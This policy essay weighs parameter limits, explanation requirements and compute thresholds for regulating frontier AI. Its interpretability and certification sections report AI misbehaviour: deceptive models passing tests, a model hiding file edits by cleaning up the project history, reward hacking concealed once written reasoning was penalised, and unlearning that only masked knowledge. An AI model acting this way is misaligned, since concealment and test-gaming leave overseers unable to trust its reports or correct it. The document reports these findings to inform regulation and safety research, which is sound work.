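Dense models, the simplest kind, use every parameter to process every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many groups of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few experts for each token.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, called its active parameters, for any one token. Lawmakers setting a 50-billion cap would have to specify whether it applied to total or active parameters, because DeepSeek-V3 would exceed the cap only if all its parameters counted.

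The total parameter count is the better number for an inspector because it can be counted from the model file. It also determines how much memory the model needs, since the router may send the next token to any expert. But the total greatly overstates how much computation the model does. Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly half as much as the 70-billion-parameter dense model. A cap on the total would therefore forbid the model that needs less compute to train and run.

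A cap on active parameters would follow computation more closely, but an inspector would need to know how the router works as well as the file's size. Users can change the number of experts the router picks, although a model usually works best with the number it was trained with. Developers could also add any number of experts, as long as the router picked only a few at a time.

Other designs also complicate a limit on parameters. Erben and colleagues describe an Nvidia technique that sets half of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip them. Lawmakers would have to decide whether those zeros count as parameters. Some image models apply the same parameters repeatedly to different parts of a picture, so they do far more computation than their size suggests. Developers of language models can similarly pass each token through the same layers several times,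 which adds computation without adding parameters.

### Precision

Developers can choose how many bits to use to store each parameter. Rounding a finished model's parameters to fewer bits, called quantisation, usually makes the model much smaller in memory and slightly less accurate. The table shows the memory needed for the parameters alone, and the smallest number of 80-gigabyte H100s that could hold them.

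| Total parameters | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 140 GB, 2 chips | 70 GB, 1 chip | 35 GB, 1 chip |
| 671 billion | 1,342 GB, 17 chips | 671 GB, 9 chips | 336 GB, 5 chips |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB, 25 chips | 1,000 GB, 13 chips | 500 GB, 7 chips |

The parameter count is the same across each row, but the hardware needed falls by up to three-quarters. A model at PauseAI's trillion-parameter limit would be too big for a cluster of 16 H100s at 16 bits but would fit easily at 8 bits. This weakens the argument that a size limit keeps models off small clusters.

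Lawmakers could instead limit the file size in bytes, which would more closely reflect the hardware needed to run a model. Developers would then have a reason to fit more parameters into the same space by using lower precision. At the extreme, researchers have built networks whose parameters take about one bit each. A cap on the parameter count would treat a one-bit parameter the same as a 16-bit one, which can hold far more information.

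If the law limited the number of parameters, developers would gain little by making each one more precise. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only slightly better than one trained with 16-bit numbers for the same number of operations.

### Splitting a system into parts

A developer who can't build one 400-billion-parameter model could build ten models with 40 billion parameters each. Software could send each question to the model best suited to it, or collect answers from all ten and keep the best. If the 50-billion cap applied to each model separately, the whole system would be legal. If it applied to their combined total, it might also forbid an ordinary product that combines separate models for speech, images and text.

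This kind of splitting may not be a very powerful loophole. Erben and colleagues think a group of models typically has no ability that all its members lack, although it can perform better overall than any one of them. A developer could match a single large model more closely by dividing one into pieces. One reply to the forum post proposed running a model a few layers at a time, so that no piece in use exceeded the maximum. A law could address this by treating parts as one model if they exchange internal numerical values rather than finished text or images. Inspectors would then have to examine how the software connects the files instead of relying on a simple parameter count.

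Developers can also combine models after training. Suppose a company copies a 40-billion-parameter model ten times and trains each copy on a different subject. If it averages the copies' corresponding parameters, it gets one model that still has 40 billion. If it uses the copies as experts in a mixture-of-experts model, the total could be as high as 400 billion. The training is the same in both cases, but a cap between those two sizes would allow only the averaged model.

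Some of what a system can do doesn't depend on its parameters. Software can search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the model's input, so the model doesn't have to store those facts. It can also let the model use a calculator or run programs. None of this adds parameters, and a limit on the size of the document collection would affect ordinary search engines too. A developer could also improve a small model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one that existed before the cap or that someone built where the cap didn't apply.

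### What a size limit adds to a compute limit

For dense models, a size limit adds very little to a compute ceiling. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a trillion-parameter model could train on only about 170 billion tokens, around 1% of what the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example used. Developers would have little reason to build such a large model and train it so little. The compute ceiling already discourages very large dense models, and it also covers small models trained for a long time, which a size limit misses.

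Mixture-of-experts models are the exception. A model with a trillion total parameters, 20 billion of them active for each token, could train on more than 8 trillion tokens within the same compute ceiling. The additional experts can store more knowledge while adding little computation per token, so the model may be more capable than its training compute suggests. A limit on total parameters would block such a model. That is the best reason to have both limits, but the combined rule would also discourage a design that makes AI cheaper to train and run.

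The effect of a size limit also depends on how a law combines it with a compute limit. Under PauseAI's proposal, the ban applies to any model that exceeds either limit, so the size limit can only add models to it. A law that applied only to models above both limits would cover fewer models than a compute limit alone, and developers could escape it by keeping their models small.

A parameter count may be more useful as evidence than as a limit. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report two estimates of training compute, one based on hardware and one based on parameters and tokens, and suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold between them as evidence that a developer has broken the rules. An inspector with the model file could count the parameters independently. If a company declared 10^23 FLOP for a 70-billion-parameter dense model, that would be enough compute to train it on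 only about 240 billion tokens. If the model performed as well as others of its size trained on 15 trillion, the inspector would have good reason to ask for the company's training records.

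## The case for forbidding AI that cannot be explained

Limits on compute and parameters apply to a model regardless of what it has learned. Some people would instead make permission depend on whether the developer can explain the model. According to Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* (2023), researchers understand exactly the arithmetic a model performs, but not why it results in the behaviour they see. That makes it hard to certify that a model is safe.

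Testing a model's behaviour only partly solves this problem, since a model capable of deception might behave well during tests and differently afterwards. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such testing to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may produce useful answers but not ones to rely on. If researchers could inspect the model's internal workings, they would have evidence that didn't depend on its honesty. A ban on unexplained AI would require the developer to produce that evidence first, so a regulator could stop a model without having to prove it dangerous.

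### Three things a law could demand

A law could require reasons for a single decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, a reliable test for a specific danger, such as a tendency to deceive users, or a full account of how the model works, detailed enough to predict its behavior in untested situations. A developer might meet one of these requirements without meeting the others. A lender could correctly name the two facts that led to a rejection without knowing how the software would treat the next applicant, and a test could detect deception without showing how it arises.

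Consumer law already requires companies to give reasons for some decisions. Proposals for the most powerful models would usually require tests or predictable limits, and few people have tried to make a full explanation a legal requirement.

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, includes "No unbounded AIs" among its safety conditions, according to *Note 1* (2024), a critique of the plan. Developers would have to know the limits of what a system can do. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe Transformative AI* covers both the dangers of unbounded systems and people's current inability to predict what future AI will be able to do. The "No unbounded AIs" condition is closer to a ban based on capability than to a demand for explanation, because a developer could meet it with a system that is obviously too weak or too narrow to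 be dangerous, without explaining how it works. *Note 1* considers the plan's conditions fairly costly and the policies needed to meet them likely to be unpopular.

One informal proposal for a British law comes closer to banning unexplained AI. It would bar companies from offering UK users any AI above a high-risk threshold without an interpretability certificate. To get one, a developer would have to demonstrate control over the parts of the model that matter most for risk, pass checks for deception, and let examiners inspect the parameters in a secure facility. If the evidence was incomplete or easy to game, the regulator would refuse the certificate, and the company would have to offer a weaker model or block British users.

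Amodei argues that interpretability is urgent, but he doesn't ask for a ban. He wants governments to make companies disclose their safety and security practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also wants controls on chip exports to China. He thinks that if those controls gave democracies a lead of one or two years, they could use part of it to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He opposes compulsory interpretability tests for now, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

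Amodei's own dates create a difficulty for this position. In 2025 he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035, though Anthropic's goal was to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. Disclosure and export controls might narrow the gap between those dates, but neither would make a company wait for interpretability. Someone who favours a ban could therefore accept almost all of Amodei's premises and still reject his conclusion.

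### Laws that already require reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders that refuse an application to give their specific reasons, or to tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't simply reply that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The regulation has no exception for complicated software. However, the lender only has to name the principal factors, such as high debts or a short employment history, and needn't explain how or why each one counted against the applicant.

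Even this modest duty already works as a ban on unexplainable AI in lending. Amodei gives mortgage assessment as a case where opacity is a legal obstacle to using AI models. Lenders can tolerate this because they have simpler ways to score applicants.

The EU's AI Act extends the idea to other uses that it classes as high-risk, including hiring. Article 13 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. When such a system contributes to a decision that significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to have the organisation explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until as late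 as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit.

Neither article requires anyone to understand the whole model, and a developer could satisfy both with an explanation that sounds reasonable but is wrong. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin based a stricter proposal on that objection in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. An explanation added afterwards is usually a second, simpler model that approximates the first. The simpler model could replace the original if the two always agreed. If they agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

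Rudin's best-known example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. Rudin suggested forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, so that nobody would have to give up accuracy.

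Rudin's argument is persuasive only for data that fits in a table with meaningful columns. No one has written a short list of rules that lets a computer hold a conversation or debug a program, so a ban on Rudin's terms would not affect today's leading models.

### What researchers can explain in late 2026

To explain a large language model, researchers have to work backwards from its parameters. Much of the recent progress concerns neurons, small units that make up much of each layer. The numbers that reach a neuron determine how active it is. The neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activity and adds the result to a running total that later layers use. If each neuron stood for one idea, researchers could label them all and follow the model's reasoning from neuron to neuron.

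Amodei recalls that Anthropic's early work found a few neurons in language models with a clear meaning, but the vast majority were a jumble of unrelated words and concepts. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each one across many of them. Researchers therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to find combinations of neurons that correspond to cleaner concepts. They call these combinations features. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in its Claude 3 Sonnet model, although Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

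Researchers can also connect features into circuits. When a Claude model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce Austin. This circuit explains a single answer, but when Amodei wrote, people had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

In 2026 several groups returned to studying individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its original evidence for superposition. He treats a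 neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

Cammarata thinks many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because the range of things they detect broadens during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the fully trained neuron might think its triggers had nothing in common.

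The estimate is much higher than in 2023, when an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. But the two figures come from different models and tools, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the methods. Cammarata calls the new audits preliminary and says the share depends on what counts as one job and how much weak activity is included. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper from Goodfire, reports that neurons can be described concisely and that their activity is predictable.

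Anthropic's work in November supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output. In an open Llama model, one neuron responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to a question about the fourth Gospel. These triggers seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent related concepts, so researchers can still read them.

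### What remains unexplained

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so Cammarata's remainder of 2–4% is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles that nobody understands. Nobody knows whether anything dangerous depends on them. Other parts of the model, such as the attention layers that move information between tokens, also need explaining.

Labelling a model's neurons does not fully explain its behaviour, which depends on how they act together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token by switching off the weakest ones until prediction error rose by 2.9%, the increase reported in Goodfire's paper. Larger models needed more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of their total.

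| Model family | Smallest and largest model tested | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

A person couldn't check an explanation with 286,000 parts for every token, even if each part had a perfect label. Software could summarise it, but a regulator would then have to trust the summary. Cammarata's 90% figure is about what individual neurons do, so these results don't refute it. The group planned a separate labelling study to test that figure.

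The neuron findings also come from open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the findings hold for models with unpublished designs, though it seems reasonable to expect that some of the work will transfer.

More fundamentally, a convincing explanation can be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard statistical methods found activity in a dead salmon that appeared to predict social emotions. The paper reports that common interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. It recommends treating each explanation as a hypothesis and testing it against specific alternatives, with a stated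 margin of uncertainty. A law would need to require at least this much, because otherwise a regulator could not tell whether a developer's well-illustrated report described the model.

### Which demands a developer could meet

Developers can meet a demand for reasons when the task is narrow and a simple model does it well. With a large language model, they can sometimes trace the main steps behind an answer, as in the Dallas example, but they can't guarantee this for every answer. A legal duty to give reasons is therefore practical for lending or hiring, where it can push companies towards simpler tools. Such a duty does little about the catastrophic risks that motivate the other proposals, because a model could give correct reasons for its loan decisions and still be dangerous when other people use it.

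Researchers can, to some extent, test a model for a specific danger. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team trained a flaw into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that comparing models' neurons before and after fine-tuning helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours. But neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

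Some evidence also comes from a leading commercial model. *Claude Mythos Preview Hides Its Reasoning*, a Substack article about Anthropic's research, describes an early version of the model that exploited a flaw to edit files and then cleaned up the project's history to hide the changes. Anthropic's analysis of such episodes reportedly found that features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active inside the model, while its written reasoning looked innocent. An inspector could treat that as a warning, but it would be weak grounds for a legal verdict on its own, since a feature for concealment might also be active when a model reads a detective story.

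A pass-or-fail test needs a known error rate, and researchers can't easily measure one because they have so few models with proven dangerous intentions. They rely on flaws they have planted themselves. Suppose a test finds 20 planted flaws out of 20. A test that misses 14% of flaws would still have about a 5% chance of doing that well:

0.86^20 ≈ 0.05.

If a test finds the planted flaw in all 20 models it is tried on, that shows with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 14% of such flaws. Showing with the same confidence that it misses fewer than 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to flaws like the planted ones, and a flaw that arose naturally might look different inside the model.

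Nobody can yet give a full account of a leading language model, one that would let someone predict its behaviour in a new situation. The findings of 2026 make such an account more plausible than it seemed three years earlier, particularly if AI systems do most of the labelling. But labelling most of the neurons is a long way from having a theory that allows such predictions.

### Would it amount to a ban?

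If a government today required developers to explain fully how their models work, every leading model would fail. The rule would in effect ban advanced AI, including uses that most people consider harmless. It could also be stricter than a compute ceiling, since many small models would fail too. A company can stay below 10^25 FLOP by stopping its training run early, but it has no comparable way to make an ordinary language model explainable.

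Lawmakers would probably have to exempt small models, so they would need a way to decide which models are large or risky enough to need explaining. The British proposal uses the EU's definition of systemic risk, with its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and adds evidence about what the system can do. An explanation rule like this would still depend on a compute threshold and share some of its weaknesses.

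Some supporters would regard prohibition as the rule's purpose. Scher and colleagues, for example, want a halt that could last for decades. For people who share that view, an explanation rule has an advantage over a fixed numerical limit because it includes the condition for lifting the ban. Companies could build again if interpretability succeeds, which Amodei estimated in 2025 might happen between 2030 and 2035.

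A more moderate defence is that the rule would direct money to interpretability research, which Amodei complains gets less attention than the constant stream of new models. Companies would have a strong reason to fund this research if they couldn't sell a product without it. A smaller commercial incentive already exists: Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability to win customers in industries that especially value explanations of decisions, and he invites competitors who dislike the idea to invest in it themselves.

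This defence works best when companies can see how to comply. A requirement to detect a particular kind of planted flaw, with a published standard that becomes stricter each year, would give a research team a definite target. If the law made only a vague demand to "explain the model", investors might conclude that no amount of spending would produce a legal product. Some would move their money to other kinds of AI or to other countries.

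The effect on research also depends on what the law prohibits. Researchers could still build and study unexplained models if only selling them were banned. If building them were banned too, researchers would eventually run out of new models to study, because the ones they use, such as Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 and the Llama models, are unexplained. They could continue to study old models, but might learn less about later designs.

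### Training a model to pass

Once a company needs a certificate to sell its model, it has a reason to optimise for the test. It needn't cheat deliberately. Suppose a deceptive model has a 5% chance of passing, and a company keeps retraining and testing until something passes. If each version is equally deceptive and has an independent chance, the probability that at least one of 20 versions passes is

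1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

The company would sell that version in good faith. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog acknowledges the same problem in Anthropic's trial-and-error approach, where repeatedly relying on one set of tests starts to create selection pressure that undermines them.

Using the test during training is more direct. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, when a model exploits a flaw in its grading to get a good score without properly doing the task. Google reported an accidental example of this use of the test in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). It had applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning.

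The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The training run was small, and Google didn't use it for any product. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. Someone who monitored only the words would have thought the model was improving. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

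A model's written reasoning is text it produces, and the neurons that produce it can perform computations that never appear in the text. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found written reasoning useful for catching reward hacking but left open whether it captures everything that matters in the model's underlying process. Google's run therefore doesn't prove that a test of neurons would fail in the same way. But training can change the neurons too. If a developer penalised a model whenever its concealment feature became active, the model might stop concealing things, or it might represent concealment in another way that the test didn't detect.

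"Unlearning" is further training intended to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that scored worse on cybersecurity questions after unlearning. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A company could have used the low scores to argue that its model was safe. Looking at the models' neurons helped expose the problem, which is a good argument for inspecting internals, as long as developers don't also train their models to pass the inspection.

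A law could forbid that, but compliance would be hard to check. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of its models' written reasoning to the reward signal. The error affected Mythos and two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. If a company can miss its own mistake, an outside inspector would need access to the training code and records to catch it. Regulators could also make tests harder to train against by keeping some secret and replacing them regularly, as the British proposal suggests, though a company would still learn something about the tests each time it failed.

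### Small models for outside study

A less demanding proposal would have companies help outsiders with the research before anyone requires a full explanation. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), of the AI company Martian, suggest in *Position* that any company releasing a frontier model should also have to publish a smaller "analog" of it, with a similar architecture and between 0.5% and 5% of the parameters. The developer would train the analog on the same data, then refine it by distillation from the larger model. The analog's parameters would be due within one to three months of the main release, under a licence that lets anyone study them. Regulators could fine companies that refused, or temporarily suspend their future releases.

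The idea works only if findings from the small model hold for the large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Researchers nearly eliminated the behaviour in a model with half a billion parameters by adjusting its internal activity. When they translated the adjustment for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to below 5%. In another experiment, adjustments found in models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters worked in a model with 8 billion.

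These results are encouraging, but they cover a small range of sizes. The larger model in each case was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues also report that the way models represent individual tokens stays very similar over a wider range, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, but this is a much simpler part of the model than whatever would produce deception. A dangerous ability might exist only in the large model, and studying the small one could then be falsely reassuring.

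Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, or roughly 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. This looks too low if the developer has to use all the same data. They assume 5,700 chip-hours for the initial training, which on H100s at 40% utilization is enough to train a dense model of this size on about 170 billion tokens. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 500,000 chip-hours and cost around $6 million at the same hourly price. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on its main model could still afford that.

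Publishing an analog carries some risk, because nobody can withdraw the parameters afterwards and distillation would pass on some of the larger model's abilities. Upadhyay and colleagues would require a security evaluation first, and the three-month limit is meant to leave time for it. Because of this delay, outside researchers would start work only after the public had begun using the full model. Studying the analog could help them develop better tests for the next generation, but the results would come too late to help a regulator decide whether to allow the current one.

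## The case for scrutiny instead of ceilings

Ceilings, size limits and explanation rules would stop a model before anyone had shown that it was dangerous. Many people who take the risks of advanced AI seriously think compute is too crude a measure for deciding which models to stop. Some would use it only to choose which models to examine. Others would regulate the companies that build them, or ban dangerous abilities directly.

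### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler think compute is the best available way to identify models that might cause large-scale harm, but a bad way to decide what should happen to them. A developer can calculate it cheaply and can't easily reduce it without making the model less capable. Models that use more compute also cost more to develop, so a high threshold doesn't affect small companies. But some models that take a lot of compute are harmless, and some that take little could be dangerous.

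Heim and Koessler therefore want thresholds to let regulators know which powerful models exist and to make companies spend money on finding out what those models can do. The results of that testing would determine which safeguards a company needs. A regulator could impose some precautions based on compute alone, as long as it could lift them if they proved unnecessary. Most AI regulation wouldn't depend on compute at all, since a hiring tool, for example, can discriminate against applicants however little compute it took to train.

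A threshold that triggers testing does less harm than a ceiling when it applies to harmless models. Suppose 100 models would exceed the threshold and five of them are dangerous. A ceiling would block all 100, including the 95 harmless ones. With a trigger, the developers of those 95 would only have to pay for testing. Neither rule would cover dangerous models below the threshold.

However, a trigger relies on the tests. If they miss a fifth of dangerous models, one of the five gets through. Let B be the benefit of one harmless model and H the harm done by one dangerous model that passes. Ignoring the cost of testing, the trigger is the better rule when

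95 × B > 1 × H.

So a ceiling is better only if a dangerous model would do more than 95 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. If the tests missed 1% of dangerous models instead of 20%, the figure would be 1,900 times. A trigger is clearly better if the danger is fraud or faulty software. If the danger is human extinction, almost no benefit is large enough to make up for a test that sometimes fails, so MIRI and its critics can agree about how accurate the tests are and still disagree about the law. The calculation also assumes that the tests come early enough to contain a dangerous model, which MIRI doubts.

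Nobody knows where to set the threshold, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it isn't even obvious whether it should rise or fall over time. Better training methods are a reason to lower it. Evidence that models of a certain size are safe would be a reason to raise it, as would a growing number of small companies that could barely afford to comply. Regulators could correct a badly placed trigger for scrutiny more easily than a badly placed ceiling, because they would be collecting evidence about the models above the trigger. Under a ceiling nobody builds those models, so any evidence for raising it has to come from elsewhere.

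### Triggers in force and in Congress

The EU's AI Act comes closest to Heim and Koessler's design. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model passes 10^25 FLOP, or after learning that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses a systemic risk, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

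These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act gives the Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission may struggle to examine every model closely if the number above 10^25 FLOP grows as fast as the Centre for the Governance of AI forecasts. It would then have to raise the threshold or concentrate on a few models and require little more than paperwork for most of the others.

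California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations but demands much less. Since 1 January 2026, any developer of a model above the threshold has had to publish a report when it releases the model, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

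SB 53 adds duties for developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The revenue condition exempts a low-revenue start-up from these added duties, even if it raises enough money for one very large training run. No official has to approve the framework or the model, so the law mainly gives the public information and makes companies keep their own promises.

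New York's legislature passed a stricter version of its RAISE Act in June 2025, which would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December, after she and legislators agreed to remove this prohibition and bring the rest close to California's law, including by adopting its $500 million revenue condition. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident, a much shorter deadline than California's.

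Neither state law covers the Claude models that, according to Sam McCandlish, advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP. California does not require Anthropic to publish a report on any of them. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful competitor could legally release an equally capable model without one. The EU's lower threshold would cover at least some of these models, and the Commission could designate others individually.

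In September 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, in the US Congress. It would require testing of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an evaluation programme. According to the text on Congress.wiki, nobody could deploy such a system without complying with the programme's requirements, which include handing over details of the system's training and architecture. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

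S. 2938 bans companies from deploying a model unless they take part in the programme, but it doesn't require the model to pass the tests. A company could cooperate fully, receive alarming results and still release its model without violating the ban. The bill focuses on what it calls adverse AI incidents, which include loss of control, scheming by the AI and threats to critical infrastructure, according to Congress Docket's summary. Officials would therefore learn about the most serious dangers but might have to ask Congress for the power to act on them.

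Congress would also keep control of the threshold. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update. That makes the threshold much harder to change than the EU's. The bill was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no later action. Like Sanders's bills, it will lapse in early January 2027.

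### Hooker's objection to compute thresholds

Much of the criticism of these laws goes back to *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which Sara Hooker wrote when she headed the research lab at the AI company Cohere. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed compute threshold to be useful. Scaling laws don't predict abilities, and developers can improve a finished model with little further training, for example by giving it tools.

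One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B, a large open model from 2023. Within a year, Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed it. The gap in compute is less dramatic than the gap in size, because Meta trained its model on far more text:

Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of the parameters of the larger, weaker model but took about a fifth of the compute to train. A training compute ceiling of 10^24 operations would have allowed Llama 3 8B and forbidden the weaker model.

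Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker raises relevant problems but overlooks the limited purpose a threshold can serve. They agree that better methods will weaken the link between a given amount of computing power and a given level of risk, but expect this to happen gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. They also don't consider more efficient methods a way around the rule, since the whole field adopts them over time.

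This reply works better against some of Hooker's points than others. A filter doesn't have to measure danger accurately, so a few harmless models above the line hardly matter, but leading models below it are a problem because nobody examines them. McCandlish's statement is evidence that this has happened with the 10^26 threshold. Compute still matters, though, since OpenAI and xAI used more than 10^26 FLOP for their flagship models and would hardly have paid for it if they could get the same results with much less. Hooker's argument is therefore strongest against a permanent number, and stronger against a ceiling than a trigger, because a ceiling gives developers no chance to show that a model above it is harmless.

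Hooker suggested that governments that wanted to use compute as a measure of risk should set a relative threshold, such as the highest few per cent of models released in a year, and combine it with other measures. A relative threshold would adjust automatically as the largest models changed. But a developer starting a long training run couldn't be sure whether its model would exceed the threshold, because that would depend on what competitors were doing in secret. A regulator could base the threshold on the previous year's models instead, but only if companies had to report how much compute they used.

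### Rules for companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose that the law should apply to large AI developers as organisations, rather than to selected models. A company would qualify based on, for instance, its total spending on AI research or total compute use in a year. They expected this to cover five to ten companies in the United States. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers as organisations, because risky financial products change too quickly for the law to list them all.

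Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, shortly before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, so that it performed better with more time to think. Many people had instead expected the next leading model to be a far larger version of GPT-4. Whether o1 would have fallen under SB 1047 is disputed. Its smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly would not have, although it beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full o1 in those subjects.

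If the law applied to OpenAI as a company, a regulator could oversee all of these models, however much compute OpenAI had used for each. An annual total of the company's compute would also include the experiments before a final training run, which per-model counts can omit.

A company-based rule also avoids some questions about what to count. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so lawmakers have to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, its training never clearly ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company using a regulated model to discover a better architecture, then using that architecture to train a powerful new model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the new model is regulated too, and what happens if people did half the work. Two states with laws that look the same could answer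 differently and end up regulating different models.

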